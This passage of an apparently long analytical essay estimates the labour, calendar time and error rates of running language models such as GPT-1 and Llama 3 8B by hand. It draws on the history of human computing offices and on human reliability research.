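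Herman Goldstine, the Army mathematician who supervised the ENIAC contract, later estimated that a typical path required about 750 multiplications. At 12 to 20 hours per path, each multiplication took 58 to 96 seconds, including the additions, table look-ups and copying that went with it. The handbook's figure of 72 seconds for a ten-digit product falls within that range.

The computers didn't always multiply. Bullynck reproduces instructions from a 1921 artillery manual that use logarithms to avoid almost all multiplication, which left nearly all the work as table lookups and addition. To multiply 2 by 3, a person looks up their logarithms, 0.301 and 0.477, adds them to get 0.778, and looks up which number has that logarithm, which is 6. At Aberdeen, a computer copied starting values onto a "trajectory sheet", looked up a logarithm and a square on the same line of a table, added, used the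 result to look up air resistance in a second table, and continued this way down a printed form.

An office running a language model could also use logarithms, by printing the logarithms of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Each multiply-add would then become two additions and a look-up, with the signs handled separately. At Nordhaus's speed for addition, and allowing ten seconds for the look-up, this would take about 25 seconds with five-digit numbers, compared with 87 seconds for multiplying and adding with a pen.

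Even with these methods, the Army's computers fell behind. *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945) reports that the laboratory had a staff of about 200, two differential analyzers and a large punched-card group. In *Before the ENIAC*, Polachek (1997) recalls that the backlog kept growing despite help from the University of Pennsylvania, and that at one point more than 100 female students were doing the work.

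Eckert and colleagues also described a job they thought nobody would attempt without an electronic machine. The job was to calculate the air pressure on a pointed shell at supersonic speed, which took about 90 multiplications at each of 1,000 points. A useful table would need about 250 such solutions, or 22.5 million multiplications. They calculated that an electromechanical computer, at one second per multiplication, would need about 8,000 hours, and they expected engineers to use a wind tunnel instead. One token from GPT-1 takes five times as many multiplications as the whole table.

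### Hashing Bitcoin with a pencil

In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff timed himself doing one round of SHA-256 on paper, and it took 16 minutes and 45 seconds. SHA-256 is the scrambling procedure that Bitcoin miners run repeatedly in search of a suitable output. Each attempt, or hash, takes 128 rounds of simple operations on 32-bit binary numbers. At Shirriff's rate, that would take 35.7 hours without a break, or four and a half eight-hour days. He gave his speed as 0.67 hashes per day.

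One round has seven additions and four bit-by-bit operations, each on 32 binary digits, or about 350 digits in all. Shirriff took roughly three seconds per digit, about the same as Nordhaus's figure for a single-digit product. Shirriff was new to the task and expected to get faster with practice. But he estimated the time for 128 rounds by multiplying his time for one, so the estimate leaves out fatigue.

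The trial is useful because Shirriff followed a machine's program exactly, as a clerk running a language model would. It's a poor guide to multiply-adds, though, since SHA-256 has no multiplication. Mistakes also matter much more in SHA-256, because one wrong digit early in a hash scrambles everything after it, whereas a small slip in a language model may leave the chosen token unchanged.

### Seconds per multiply-add

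The figures for professional computers come from work with longer numbers than a model needs. Table-makers carried ten or more digits because other people would use their results in further calculations. GPT-1's printed weights have only six decimal places, and with four-bit weights the worker reads each product off the prepared strip and only has to add it.

| Method | Numbers | Seconds per multiply-add | How the time divides |
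|---|---|---|---|
| Pen and paper | five digits each | 87 | 80 to multiply, 7 to add |
| Pen and paper | three digits each | about 40 | 29 to multiply, 8 to add |
| Desk calculator | ten digits, every result copied out | 101 | 72 to multiply, 29 to add |
| Desk calculator | short, total kept in the machine | about 10 | 4 to key in, 2 for the machine, 4 to find the place and clear |
| Look up and add, with a pen | four-bit weights | about 10 | 3 to look up, 7 to add |
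| Look up and add, with an adding machine | four-bit weights | about 5 | 3 to look up, 2 to add |

The 87-second and 101-second figures are based on published speeds. The other rows adjust those speeds for shorter numbers, and the three seconds for a look-up is an assumption. In the 87-second row, the worker rounds each product to five digits before adding it.

For GPT-1 as weights.press prints it, the 10-second desk calculator row fits best, provided the pages are arranged so that a worker can finish one total at a time. The last two rows fit a model with four-bit weights. Long multiplication with a pen makes sense only if machines aren't allowed.

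The shorter times are probably optimistic for a full day's work. The handbook's operator took 29 seconds for a calculation that the machine did almost instantly. The numbers were long, but the 29 seconds also included writing, checking, and any pauses during an eight-hour day. At 10 seconds per multiply-add, each person would complete 2,880 a day.

### How the offices divided the work

Each person's speed matters less if many people can work at once. In three projects, managers split up long calculations by giving most of the staff one or two very simple tasks.

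In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony took charge of producing vast logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the revolutionary government, which wanted to divide the circle into decimal units. He based his plan on Adam Smith's account of pin-making. Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines, described the arrangement in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight trained calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and laid out the sheets, and sixty to eighty others filled them in by adding and subtracting. Nine-tenths of the last group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. According to Babbage, they usually made fewer mistakes than the people who knew more.

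The method of differences made this possible. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 more than the last. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but over a short stretch a few layers of gaps approximate them closely enough for someone who can only add to fill in a page of them.

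Each line depends on the one above, so a mistake carries into the lines that follow. If the worker writes 8 instead of 9 for the last gap, the next squares come out as 24, 34 and 46 instead of 25, 36 and 49, and the error keeps growing. The trained calculators had worked out the values at regular intervals in advance, so a stretch that went wrong would not match the next known value. De Prony also had the whole set of tables calculated in two copies.

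A model's tables of weights are easier to divide among people. The 2,304 totals from GPT-1's first table don't depend on one another, so 2,304 people could each work on one. They would all have to finish before anyone could start the next step.

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson ran into the problem of waiting for one's neighbours when he tried to forecast the weather by arithmetic. He did a trial run by hand while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War, and published it in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). Drawing up the forms and working out a six-hour change for two columns of air took him most of six weeks. He did most of the multiplying on a slide rule, which is accurate to about three digits.

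Richardson calculated that the pressure would rise by 145 millibars in six hours, but it hardly changed. He had done the arithmetic very well, since the meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the calculation on a computer in *The Emergence of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2006) and got almost the same figure. The error came from small inconsistencies between wind and pressure in the starting measurements, which the method amplified into an enormous change. In Turing's terms, this was an error of conclusion rather than an error of functioning.

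Richardson thought a practised computer might work ten times faster than he had. Even at that speed, he estimated that keeping up with the weather would take 32 people for each of 2,000 patches of the globe, or 64,000 in all. He imagined them in a round hall with a map of the world painted on its walls. Each person or group would work on one equation, or part of one, for the patch of map where they sat, and display their latest numbers on signs for their neighbours to read. A conductor in the middle would shine a rosy light on regions that were running ahead and a blue light on those that were behind.

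Nobody built the hall, but it would have needed the lights because a group that finishes its patch early can't go on until its neighbours catch up, so the slowest group sets the pace for everyone. *Faster, Faster* treats this as a hard limit on human computing, because nobody could coordinate a team's work effectively once it grew too large. The chapter gives no figure for that size. The offices in the historical record had tens or hundreds of people, so Richardson's 64,000 is far more than managers have tried to coordinate.

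The Mathematical Tables Project in New York was among the largest groups of human computers. The Works Progress Administration, a US agency that found jobs for the unemployed during the Depression, opened it in 1938, and it grew to about 450 clerks. Arnold Lowan ran the project, and the mathematician Gertrude Blanch planned the calculations. Many of the clerks had little schooling, and at first they had very few calculating machines.

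David Alan Grier describes the routine in *When Computers Were Human* (2005). The clerks worked in four groups. The largest only added, the second subtracted, the third multiplied by a single digit, and the fourth and most skilled did long division. They wrote positive numbers in black and negative ones in red. A wall poster gave the adders their rules: black plus black is black, red plus red is red, and if one number is black and the other red, the sheet goes to group 2. Blanch built checks into the worksheets, and the project's tables became known for their accuracy.

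Running a language model would suit this kind of office well. Nearly all the staff would do multiply-adds, and a small, better-trained group could handle the normalisation, the powers of e and the division. About half the weights are negative, so staff could easily drop a minus sign, and using colour to mark signs would help with that too.

### Errors in published tables

Printed tables contained many mistakes. In the best-known survey, published in an 1834 *Edinburgh Review* article on Babbage's calculating engine, the science writer Dionysius Lardner took forty volumes of tables at random and found 3,700 errors in their own lists of corrections.

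Some of the corrections were wrong too. The *Nautical Almanac*, which sailors used to find their position, published a list of nineteen errors in a well-known book of logarithms. One of the nineteen corrections contained a mistake. A later almanac tried to fix it but made another mistake, which a third notice had to correct.

Lardner was arguing that the government should pay for Babbage's machine, so he had good reason to dwell on the worst cases. His total is also hard to turn into a rate, because the volumes varied in length. A table that the Dutch publisher Adriaan Vlacq brought out in 1628 is more useful because its size is known. It gave the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100,000 to ten decimal places, and later users found 603 errors in it. One nineteenth-century writer thought this a modest number for an original calculation with more than 2.1 million printed figures. That is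 one error in about 3,500 figures, or in roughly 170 logarithms.

Some of those errors were probably the printer's fault. Until the twentieth century, a copyist and a typesetter handled every table after the computers had finished it. According to Engineering Research Associates, a main reason punched-card machines were more accurate was that they could print a table ready to photograph, so nobody had to copy it. Clerks running a model by hand would not need a typesetter for their working, but they would be copying numbers from sheet to sheet all day.

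De Prony's tables were never printed in full because the government ran out of money, so their errors come from the computers and copyists. F. Lefort compared the two manuscript copies and described them in 1858, and in the 1870s he and the Scottish table-maker Edward Sang argued in print about how reliable they were. The method also caused some errors. Small rounding errors in the starting gaps add up as a worker goes down the page, so the last few decimals can drift even when every addition is right.

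William Shanks, an English schoolmaster who spent many years calculating π, made the most famous single error. In 1873 he published π to 707 decimal places. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson recalculated it with a different formula and found that Shanks's digits were wrong from the 528th place onward. The mistake had stood for about seventy years because checking it meant redoing most of the work, and almost nobody had a reason to.

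Shanks's digits show the risk of running a model by hand for many tokens, where each step uses the results of earlier ones. But they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the 527 correct digits don't show how many thousands of divisions and subtractions he did correctly along the way.

All of these figures count only the errors that remained after the computers, and usually a second set of people, had checked the work and corrected the mistakes they found. If checkers caught nine mistakes in ten, the computers had made ten times as many as the tables show. The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Measuring the raw error rate, p, requires experiments in which somebody watches people calculate and counts every mistake.

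### When separate computers made the same mistake

The standard precaution was to give the same calculation to two people and compare their results. This misses any mistake that both people make, which Lardner reported happened quite often. He wrote that de Prony had several times received the same wrong result from three or more computers working separately.

Lardner's best example is an error in the position of a star, Kappa Cephei, in a catalogue published by the Astronomical Society. Two people had calculated the position independently and agreed in every figure. A third, William Stratford, examined the catalogue carefully and didn't notice the error. The astronomer Francis Baily later suspected a mistake, but when he recalculated the position he got the same wrong answer. He had made the same slip as the first two people, and saw it only when he went through his calculation again.

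Lardner didn't count how often this happened, and people retell strange coincidences more often than uneventful checks. But it is easy to explain. People who follow the same instructions with the same tables meet the same awkward steps, and where one person makes a mistake, the next is more likely to make one too.

Results can also agree because one person copied from another. Nevil Maskelyne, who founded the *Nautical Almanac* in the 1760s, gave each month's work to two computers in different places and had a third person compare the results. Around 1770 he dismissed two of his computers, Joseph Keech and Reuben Robbins, for copying from each other. Table-makers copied too. In 1827 Babbage traced six errors from Vlacq's logarithms through two centuries of later tables, including a set printed in China. Comparing those tables with one another would not have revealed the errors.

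The printed volumes of weights for a hand-run model have the same weakness. If a 3 looks like an 8, every clerk using that edition is likely to misread it, and a clerk who repeats the work as a check will get the same wrong total.

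## How many years of labour one token would take

A few people have published estimates of the labour for one token, but their results are off by factors of two to a hundred. With the arithmetic corrected, one token takes decades of work for GPT-1 and up to millions of work-years for the largest dense models.

### Published estimates

The weights.press booklet puts one GPT-1 token at 116 million operations, at five seconds each. A person who works eight hours a day without a break can do 5,760 a day. The booklet gives the total as about 201 days, but its decimal point is two places off, and the correct figure is about 20,100 days. That is 55 years of working every day, or 81 work-years of 2,000 hours.

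The booklet makes the same error in its second figure, eleven years for a reply of twenty words. Eleven years is twenty times the mistaken 201 days, so the figure should be about 1,100 years. Even that is too low under the booklet's own rules, which don't use a cache. Starting from a one-token prompt, they require 18.5 billion multiply-adds, or about 8,800 years. According to the booklet, a computer running GPT-1 takes about 30 milliseconds per token. A person needs 580 million seconds, so the computer is about 19 billion times as fast.

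Sivarajan (2025), an entry in a contest for Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a few round numbers), overestimates the labour instead. It also allows five seconds per multiply-add, and it estimates 35,000 work-years per token for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. But it assumes 50 billion multiply-adds per token, when the model needs about 8 billion.

The excess has two causes. Sivarajan counted two multiply-adds per parameter instead of one, probably by confusing them with floating-point operations, of which there are two per parameter. Sivarajan then raised the resulting 16 billion to 50 billion to allow for attention, feed-forward layers and other work. But the 8 billion parameters already include the feed-forward tables, and comparing a token with forty earlier ones adds only about 0.1%. At the speed Sivarajan used, 8 billion multiply-adds would take about 5,600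 work-years. The operation count was still described as "well-reasoned" in one of the contest's evaluation runs.

Sivarajan wanted to compare the labour of working through a short question and answer in Chinese by hand, 15 to 40 tokens in all, with that of building a city. Sivarajan estimated that Brasília took about 300,000 work-years to build for half a million inhabitants, so the original total of 500,000 to 1.5 million work-years would build a city for one to two million. The corrected total of 83,000 to 220,000 work-years would build one for 140,000 to 370,000.

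The slowest published speed comes from *KV cache*, a chapter of an online book about language models. Its author took 12 minutes to multiply 0.1234567 by 0.9876543 on paper, then applied that time to each operation of a 20-layer model answering "Please tell me about Paris" in twenty tokens. The chapter estimates that the answer would take over six million years without stored keys and values (277 billion floating-point operations) and half a million years with them (23 billion).

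Those figures count years of work without sleep, so the second would be 2.3 million work-years. It is also about twice too high, because half of the 23 billion operations are additions, and adding two seven-digit numbers takes much less than 12 minutes. Counting 11.5 billion multiply-adds at 12 minutes each gives 1.15 million work-years for the answer, or 58,000 per token. For comparison, an Apple IIe home computer from 1983, which the author timed at 18 multiplications a second, would finish the 23 billion operations in about 40 years.

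In an article about supercomputers in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, the writer estimated that adding two 16-digit numbers by hand takes 20 seconds after some practice, multiplying them takes five minutes and dividing them takes six. An even mix of the three averages about 225 seconds per operation. At that rate, somebody working ten hours a day, six days a week, from age 15 to 75 would complete about three million operations.

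The article also estimates that a person would need about a trillion years to work through a weather simulation that takes four hours on a machine doing a trillion operations a second. This estimate is ten times too high, also because of an arithmetic error: four hours at that speed is 1.44 × 10^16 operations, not the 1.44 × 10^17 given in the article. The error doesn't affect the hand rate. At 320 seconds for a multiplication and an addition, one GPT-1 token would take 55 of these sixty-year working lives. The article says that the problems of early scientific computing took perhaps a million operations each, so they could in theory be done with pencil and paper. One GPT-1 token takes 232 times as many operations.

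Most of the gap between these speeds comes from the length of the numbers and the skill of the person. Multiplying two 16-digit numbers takes 256 single-digit products, so five minutes allows 1.2 seconds for each. That is ambitious, since at Nordhaus's pace of about 3 seconds per product the multiplication would take almost 14 minutes. In *KV cache*, the author took 12 minutes to multiply two seven-digit numbers, or nearly 15 seconds for each of the 49 products. We'd expect that pace from someone who, as the paper admits, may never have multiplied such long numbers before.

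### Models small enough to run by hand

The language models that people run by hand leave out most of what GPT-1 does. *Pen & Paper LM 160* has 160 parameters and a vocabulary of twelve words, including TASK, PLAN, DO, CHECK and DONE. It predicts the next word from the last two.

Suppose the text is the single word TASK, which the rules count twice, as both the previous word and the current one.

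1. The worker looks up a row of four numbers for TASK as the previous word, (−1, −2, 0, 0), and another for TASK as the current word, (0, −1, 1, 2).
2. Adding these to a fixed row, (1, 1, 1, 2), gives (0, −2, 2, 4). Negative numbers become zero, which leaves (0, 0, 2, 4).
3. The worker multiplies this list by a table of four rows and twelve columns and adds a fixed number to each of the twelve totals. PLAN gets 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 − 2 = 12. The next best words, DO and CHECK, get 1.

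So PLAN follows TASK. In the next step, all four numbers in the list are zero or less, and the fixed numbers alone determine the choice of DO. The model then produces CHECK and DONE, and stops.

A token takes at most 48 multiplications, nearly all of single digits, which is four minutes' work at five seconds each. Like GPT-1, the model has weights, activations and scores, but it has no attention, no normalisation and only one layer between input and scores. Two places with twelve possible words each make 144 combinations, so a card with 144 answers would replace all 160 parameters.

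*LLMs Unplugged*, a project by the Cybernetic Studio at the Australian National University, makes books that are lists of this kind. The studio counts how often each word follows another in a novel and prints the counts. In the *Frankenstein* volume, a reader who reaches the word "abandoned" rolls a ten-sided die. One to three gives a comma, four to six gives "his", seven to nine gives "me", and ten means roll again. Producing a word takes a few seconds and no multiplication. More than 400 people, from primary-school pupils to senior civil servants, have taken part in the project's workshops, where they also train a model by counting words in a children's book.

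These books show how a system can write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. They leave out the forward pass, which limits how much earlier text they can use. *Frankenstein* comes in editions based on the one, two or three preceding words, and the two-word edition is noticeably more coherent than the one-word edition but also considerably thicker. GPT-1's vocabulary allows 1.6 billion pairs of tokens, and GPT-1 can take in 512 tokens at once, so nobody could print a list with an entry for every possible text of that length. The forward pass uses the 116 million multiply-adds to calculate an answer, even for a text that has never occurred before.

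A small model can also have attention. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes choosing every weight of a working model in one evening. The model has a design similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-2 and can continue a simple sequence. Writing fluent English takes at least a few million parameters, according to the same post. With three million parameters, each token would take two work-years at five seconds per multiply-add, or 36 work-years with pen and paper, so even the smallest model that could write a decent sentence would be too much work for one person.

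### Work-years per token

To compare models fairly, we use the same three speeds for all of them. Both weights.press and Sivarajan chose five seconds, which suits a clerk who looks up each product and adds it on a machine. Eighty-seven seconds is the pen-and-paper speed for five-digit numbers. Seven seconds is the time for a pen-and-paper addition alone, so it assumes four-bit weights and that finding each product takes no time.

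At five seconds per operation, one GPT-1 token takes 116 million × 5 = 580 million seconds. A work-year has 7.2 million seconds, so this is about 81 years of labour. The other figures use the same calculation with the operation counts worked out earlier.

| Model | One token, 5 seconds | One token, 7 seconds | One token, 87 seconds | 500 tokens, 5 seconds | 500 tokens, 87 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
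| GPT-1 | 81 | 113 | 1,400 | 40,000 | 700,000 |
| A dense model with 8 billion parameters | 5,600 | 7,800 | 97,000 | 2.8 million | 48 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11,000 | 16,000 | 190,000 | 5.6 million | 97 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 72,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 million | 36 million | 630 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 280,000 | 390,000 | 4.9 million | 140 million | 2.4 billion |

All the figures are in work-years. They leave out the prompt, the extra attention calculations a long text needs and the steps between the tables, which together add a modest amount of work in a short exchange. They also leave out supervision and checking. Having a second person repeat every step would double the figures.

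The method of multiplying matters about as much as the choice of model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has thirteen times as many active parameters as the 8-billion model. Yet clerks who only look up products and add them would need 100,000 work-years for one of its tokens, almost the same as clerks doing long multiplication would need for one token of the smaller model. The seven-second figures are realistic only for a model released with four-bit weights, such as Kimi K3.

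The operation counts for open models are nearly exact, so almost all the uncertainty in the table is about speed, which ranges from 5 to 87 seconds, a factor of 17. An office with calculators would probably take two or three times as long as the five-second figures, allowing for tired staff and page-turning. An office with only pens would probably take at least as long as the 87-second figures.

For closed models, the operation count is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 (2025) uses 100 to 600 billion floating-point operations per token, or 50 to 300 billion multiply-adds. One token would therefore take 35,000 to 210,000 work-years at five seconds per multiply-add, or 600,000 to 3.6 million at 87 seconds. The midpoint of the estimated operation count is higher than the count for Kimi K3.1 Pro and lower than the count for Llama 3.1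 405B.

Five hundred tokens is about 375 words, at the conversion rate in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*. The paper equates 2,000 tokens with 1,500 words, a length it considers too long for a typical reply. A model that reasons before it answers writes far more. Epoch AI uses an average of 4,000 tokens per message in its estimate for GPT-5, presumably because the reasoning counts as well. At that length, the 500-token figures in the table would be eight times higher.

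Clerks working at the fastest speed in the table would take 36 million work-years to produce 500 tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer charges ten dollars per million output tokens, according to Metro Libre, so 500 tokens from the model cost half a cent.

### Calendar time with unlimited workers

Dividing the work-years by the number of workers gives the calendar time, as long as everybody stays busy. De Prony's largest group had up to seventy-five people, according to *Human computers, the labourious history of computing*. Seventy-five people would need thirteen months to produce one GPT-1 token at five seconds per multiply-add, and almost nineteen years with pens. At the faster speed, the 450 clerks of the Mathematical Tables Project would need nine weeks for a GPT-1 token and twelve years for a token from the 8-billion-parameter model.

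Adding workers saves time only up to a point. Enough people could do all the multiplications for one table at once, but they would still have to work through the layers, and the steps within each layer, in order.

Adding up the products takes several rounds, even with unlimited clerks. One clerk adding eight products must do seven additions, one after another. If the products are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, four clerks can add them in pairs to get 4, 5, 14 and 8. Two clerks then add those to get 9 and 22, and one adds the last pair to get 31. That takes three rounds instead of seven. Doubling the number of products adds only one more round, so 4,096 products take twelve.

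Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. In its feed-forward step, two tables used side by side expand the list to 14,336 numbers, and a third shrinks it back to 4,096. This estimate assumes one worker for every product, 80 seconds for a multiplication and 7 seconds for an addition. A table with 4,096 inputs needs twelve rounds of adding, so it takes 80 + 12 × 7 = 164 seconds. The shrinking table has 14,336 inputs, so it needs fourteen rounds and takes 178 seconds.

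The steps between the tables are slower than they look. A division takes about 96 seconds if it is a fifth longer than a multiplication, as in the Dr. Dobb's estimates, and 100 seconds is a reasonable guess for looking up a root or a power of e and interpolating. For a token that follows about 500 others, one layer then takes:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values (all at once) | 164 |
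| Comparing the query with the keys and mixing the values | 272 |
| Softmax | 293 |
| Attention output | 164 |
| Stretching (two tables at once) | 164 |
| Shrinking | 178 |
| Normalisation, twice | 1,040 |
| Activation function, marking positions, adding results back to the list | 281 |
| One layer | 2,556 |

That is 43 minutes per layer and 22.7 hours for all 32. A last normalisation, scoring the vocabulary and finding the highest score add about twelve minutes, so one token takes at least about 23 hours of non-stop work. The multiplications by the tables, which are nearly all of the labour, take only six of those hours. Normalisation takes more than nine hours, despite being a negligible part of the labour, because it consists of six short jobs in a row and the whole workforce has to wait for each to finish.

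A 500-token answer would take 500 times as long as one token, or about sixteen months of nonstop work, because workers must finish each token before starting the next. But the tokens of a prompt are all known in advance, so a large enough workforce could take them through each layer together.

The stretching step needs 4,096 × 14,336 = 59 million workers for each of its two tables, or 117 million in total. The vocabulary table is the largest, with 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, so it needs 525 million workers, about one in sixteen people alive. Each worker would do one multiplication, and then they would add up the results. If 117 million workers did up to five multiplications each instead, they would finish less than six minutes later.

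Even in the smaller office, people would spend more than nine-tenths of their time waiting, so a much smaller workforce would be nearly as fast. The 8 billion multiply-adds take 193 million hours at 87 seconds each. Dividing that by the number of workers, then adding the 23 hours that extra workers can't remove, gives a fair estimate of the total time. A million people would need about 216 hours, or 27 eight-hour days. Ten million would need 42 hours, and a hundred million would need 25. Beyond roughly eight million people, most of the time goes into waiting for earlier steps, so hiring more hardly helps.

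### Passing the paper

These times assume that each number reaches the next person as soon as somebody writes it down. With one worker per product, clerks would pass on nearly every product or partial sum on a slip of paper, about 7.5 billion slips for one token. At five seconds a slip, passing them would take 5,200 work-years, almost as much as the entire calculation at five seconds per multiply-add. Even if every slip went only to the next desk, this would add about five hours to the 23 hours.

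It would be more practical to give each clerk a batch of 64 multiply-adds. The clerk would keep a running total and pass on one slip instead of 64, and the office would need 1.8 million people instead of 117 million. Each batch would take an hour and a half, and a token would take about 28 eight-hour days. The office would still need 28 times as many people as Richardson imagined in his forecasting hall.

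Distance is a bigger problem than the number of slips. The results of each step must reach everyone who works on the next one, and in the stretching step every number in the list goes to 28,672 people. Results have to be sent out at least six times per layer, or 192 times per token. If 117 million people had two square metres each, they would fill a square 15 kilometres on a side. Crossing it on foot takes three hours, so messengers would add about 24 days to a calculation that otherwise takes one. Telephones would remove most of this delay, but only if somebody could dictate thousands of numbers at once to the right people.

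Workers would also have to move the stored keys and values. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates that Mistral 7B, which has nearly the same shape as Llama 3 8B, stores about 65,000 numbers for every token. By the thousandth token, the attention workers would have to consult 65 million numbers, which would fill some 33,000 pages at the density of the GPT-1 volumes.

Computers are also slowed by having to read the weights. The article calculates the minimum time per token from how fast a chip can read them from memory, ignoring the arithmetic. A high-end gaming graphics card needs at least 14.1 milliseconds to read Mistral 7B's 14.2 gigabytes of weights. Half a billion people with pens and instant communication would take almost six million times as long.

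In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Foreman imagined a few billion clerks with books of weights and a postal system that matches the model's layers, and guessed that they might produce one output "in a couple hundred years". The arithmetic itself would take only 50 minutes with a pen if three billion clerks shared Kimi K3's 104 billion multiply-adds, since each would have about 35 to do.

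But the guess is reasonable if each postal delivery takes a day. Moonshot AI lists 93 layers for Kimi K3, so at six deliveries per layer, one token would take 558 days. Two hundred years would be enough for about 130 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

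## How often people make mistakes in arithmetic

All of these times assume that nobody makes a mistake. To know how many mistakes to expect, we need the error rate, p. Some of the evidence for p comes from experiments in which researchers counted the mistakes. The rest comes from safety engineers, who need error rates to work out how likely accidents are and often had to rely on judgement instead of counts.

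### Experiments that counted mistakes

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes an experiment in which twelve experienced inspectors measured the positions of nine holes in a steel plate. For each measurement, the inspector read a gauge and a meter, decided whether the value was positive or negative, and wrote it down. The inspector then added, subtracted and divided to get a six-digit answer. The group made 9 arithmetic errors in 698 opportunities, or 1.3%.

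Nine errors is a small number, so the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.4%. Each answer took several steps, so the rate for a single addition or division was probably lower.

The handbook also reports experiments from the 1950s that counted errors per digit. University students got about 0.2% of digits wrong in addition, subtraction and division, and 0.3% in multiplication. Naval cadets got 0.7% wrong in addition and 1.6% in subtraction. Both groups had to work fast as well as accurately, whereas the inspectors' instructions stressed accuracy.

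Suppose a clerk multiplies two five-digit numbers, rounds the product to five digits and adds it to a five-digit total. If the students' error rates apply to each digit of the answer, the product has a 1.5% chance of being wrong and the sum 1.0%, so about 2.5% of these multiply-adds would contain a mistake. With three-digit numbers, 1.5% would. At the cadets' rates, the clerk would get 3.5% of five-digit additions and 7.7% of five-digit subtractions wrong. The clerk would subtract about as often as add, because about half of a model's weights are negative.

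*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews research on human error and puts the error rate for simple but non-trivial mental acts, including calculating, at 1% to 5%. In 14 laboratory experiments, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets and got 3.9% of the cells wrong.

Filling in a spreadsheet cell is only partly like doing a multiply-add, because the person decides what to calculate and the computer does the arithmetic, while a clerk running a language model would only have to do the arithmetic. In one of the spreadsheet experiments, 45% of the errors were errors of logic, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical slips, such as typing the wrong digit or pointing to the wrong cell. In another, only 3% were mechanical. If we apply those two shares to the average error rate of 3.9%, people made mechanical slips in between about 0.1% and 0.9% of cells.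 That range is a better guide than the average to how accurately a clerk would copy and key in numbers, but it doesn't include mistakes in arithmetic.

*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), an earlier review, gives a similar rate of 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical acts such as typing a character or a word. Entering a six-digit weight and a four-digit activation on a desk calculator takes ten keystrokes. If the rate applies to each keystroke, 2% to 5% of multiply-adds would include a keying mistake, compared with 0.4% to 1% if it applies to each whole number. Someone using a calculator can therefore still make about as many mistakes as a clerk with a pen, even though the calculator multiplies correctly.

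### Estimates from nuclear safety

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) lists error rates for the people who ran and repaired American nuclear power plants, which the study needed to estimate the risk of accidents. The rate for simple arithmetic is 3 in 100, assuming that people look over their work but don't repeat the calculation on another piece of paper. The rate for general slips, such as misreading a label and choosing the wrong switch, is 3 in 1,000.

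These rates are largely expert judgement. Data on errors in nuclear plants were scarce, so two specialists started from the little there was and adjusted it after interviewing staff, watching them work, and studying their written procedures and photographs of the controls. They estimated the rate for each task separately, and their estimates always agreed to the nearest factor of ten. But because they had looked at the same material, both could have been wrong in the same direction. This was acceptable because the study's results only had to be accurate to within about a factor of ten.

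Swain and Guttmann built on that work five years later. They chose 1% for arithmetic in general, with a range of 0.5% to 5%. This was also a judgement, but they supported it with counts of mistakes made by the inspectors, students and cadets. They gave much lower rates for reading and writing down single numbers.

| Task | Share wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors calculating a six-digit position | 1.3% of answers | 9 errors counted in 698 |
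| Students multiplying | 0.3% of digits | counted |
| Students adding, subtracting or dividing | 0.2% of digits | counted |
| Cadets adding | 0.7% of digits | counted |
| Cadets subtracting | 1.6% of digits | counted |
| Building a spreadsheet | 3.9% of cells | counted in 14 experiments |
| Simple arithmetic, 1975 study | 3% | judgement |
| Arithmetic in general, 1980 handbook | 1% (0.5% to 5%) | judgement, informed by counts |
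| Reading a digital display | 0.1% (0.05% to 0.5%) | judgement |
| Writing down a number of more than three digits | 0.1% (0.05% to 0.5%) | judgement |
| Reading a graph | 1% (0.5% to 5%) | judgement |
| Reading a cluttered printout | 5% (1% to 20%) | judgement |

A page of GPT-1's printed weights, with 2,000 numbers in 16 columns, is probably harder to read than a digital display and easier than a cluttered printout. The error rates for reading the display and the printout differ by a factor of fifty, so the layout of the page could matter as much as the skill of the clerk.

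### The lowest rate that specialists would accept

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study used no human error rate below 1 in 100,000, even when multiplying the probabilities gave a lower one. In one example, a technician adjusts four racks of equipment with a test instrument on the wrong setting. The analysts put the chance of the original mistake at 1 in 100, and the chance of failing to notice it at each later rack also at 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 100 million chance of getting all four racks wrong, which the analysts rejected as too low. They explained that specialists had seen "the impossible" happen and distrusted rates below 1 in 100,000 "for any but the very simplest human acts". Swain and Guttmann set their minimum five times higher, at 1 in 20,000.

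No experiment has established either limit, and running one would be hard. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, somebody would have to check a million operations against known answers to see about ten mistakes. Doing that many operations at ten seconds each would take 1.4 work-years.

For a clerk working alone, 1 in 100,000 is about the most optimistic error rate that anyone could defend. Some people might do better on a very easy step, but a multiply-add is harder because the clerk has to find two numbers, multiply them, keep track of the sign and add. The study also applied its minimum error rate to tasks in which a second person checked the first person's work.

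The commission's staff later criticised this way of estimating. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write that many conventional methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect regulators' decisions.

### Practice, boredom and speed

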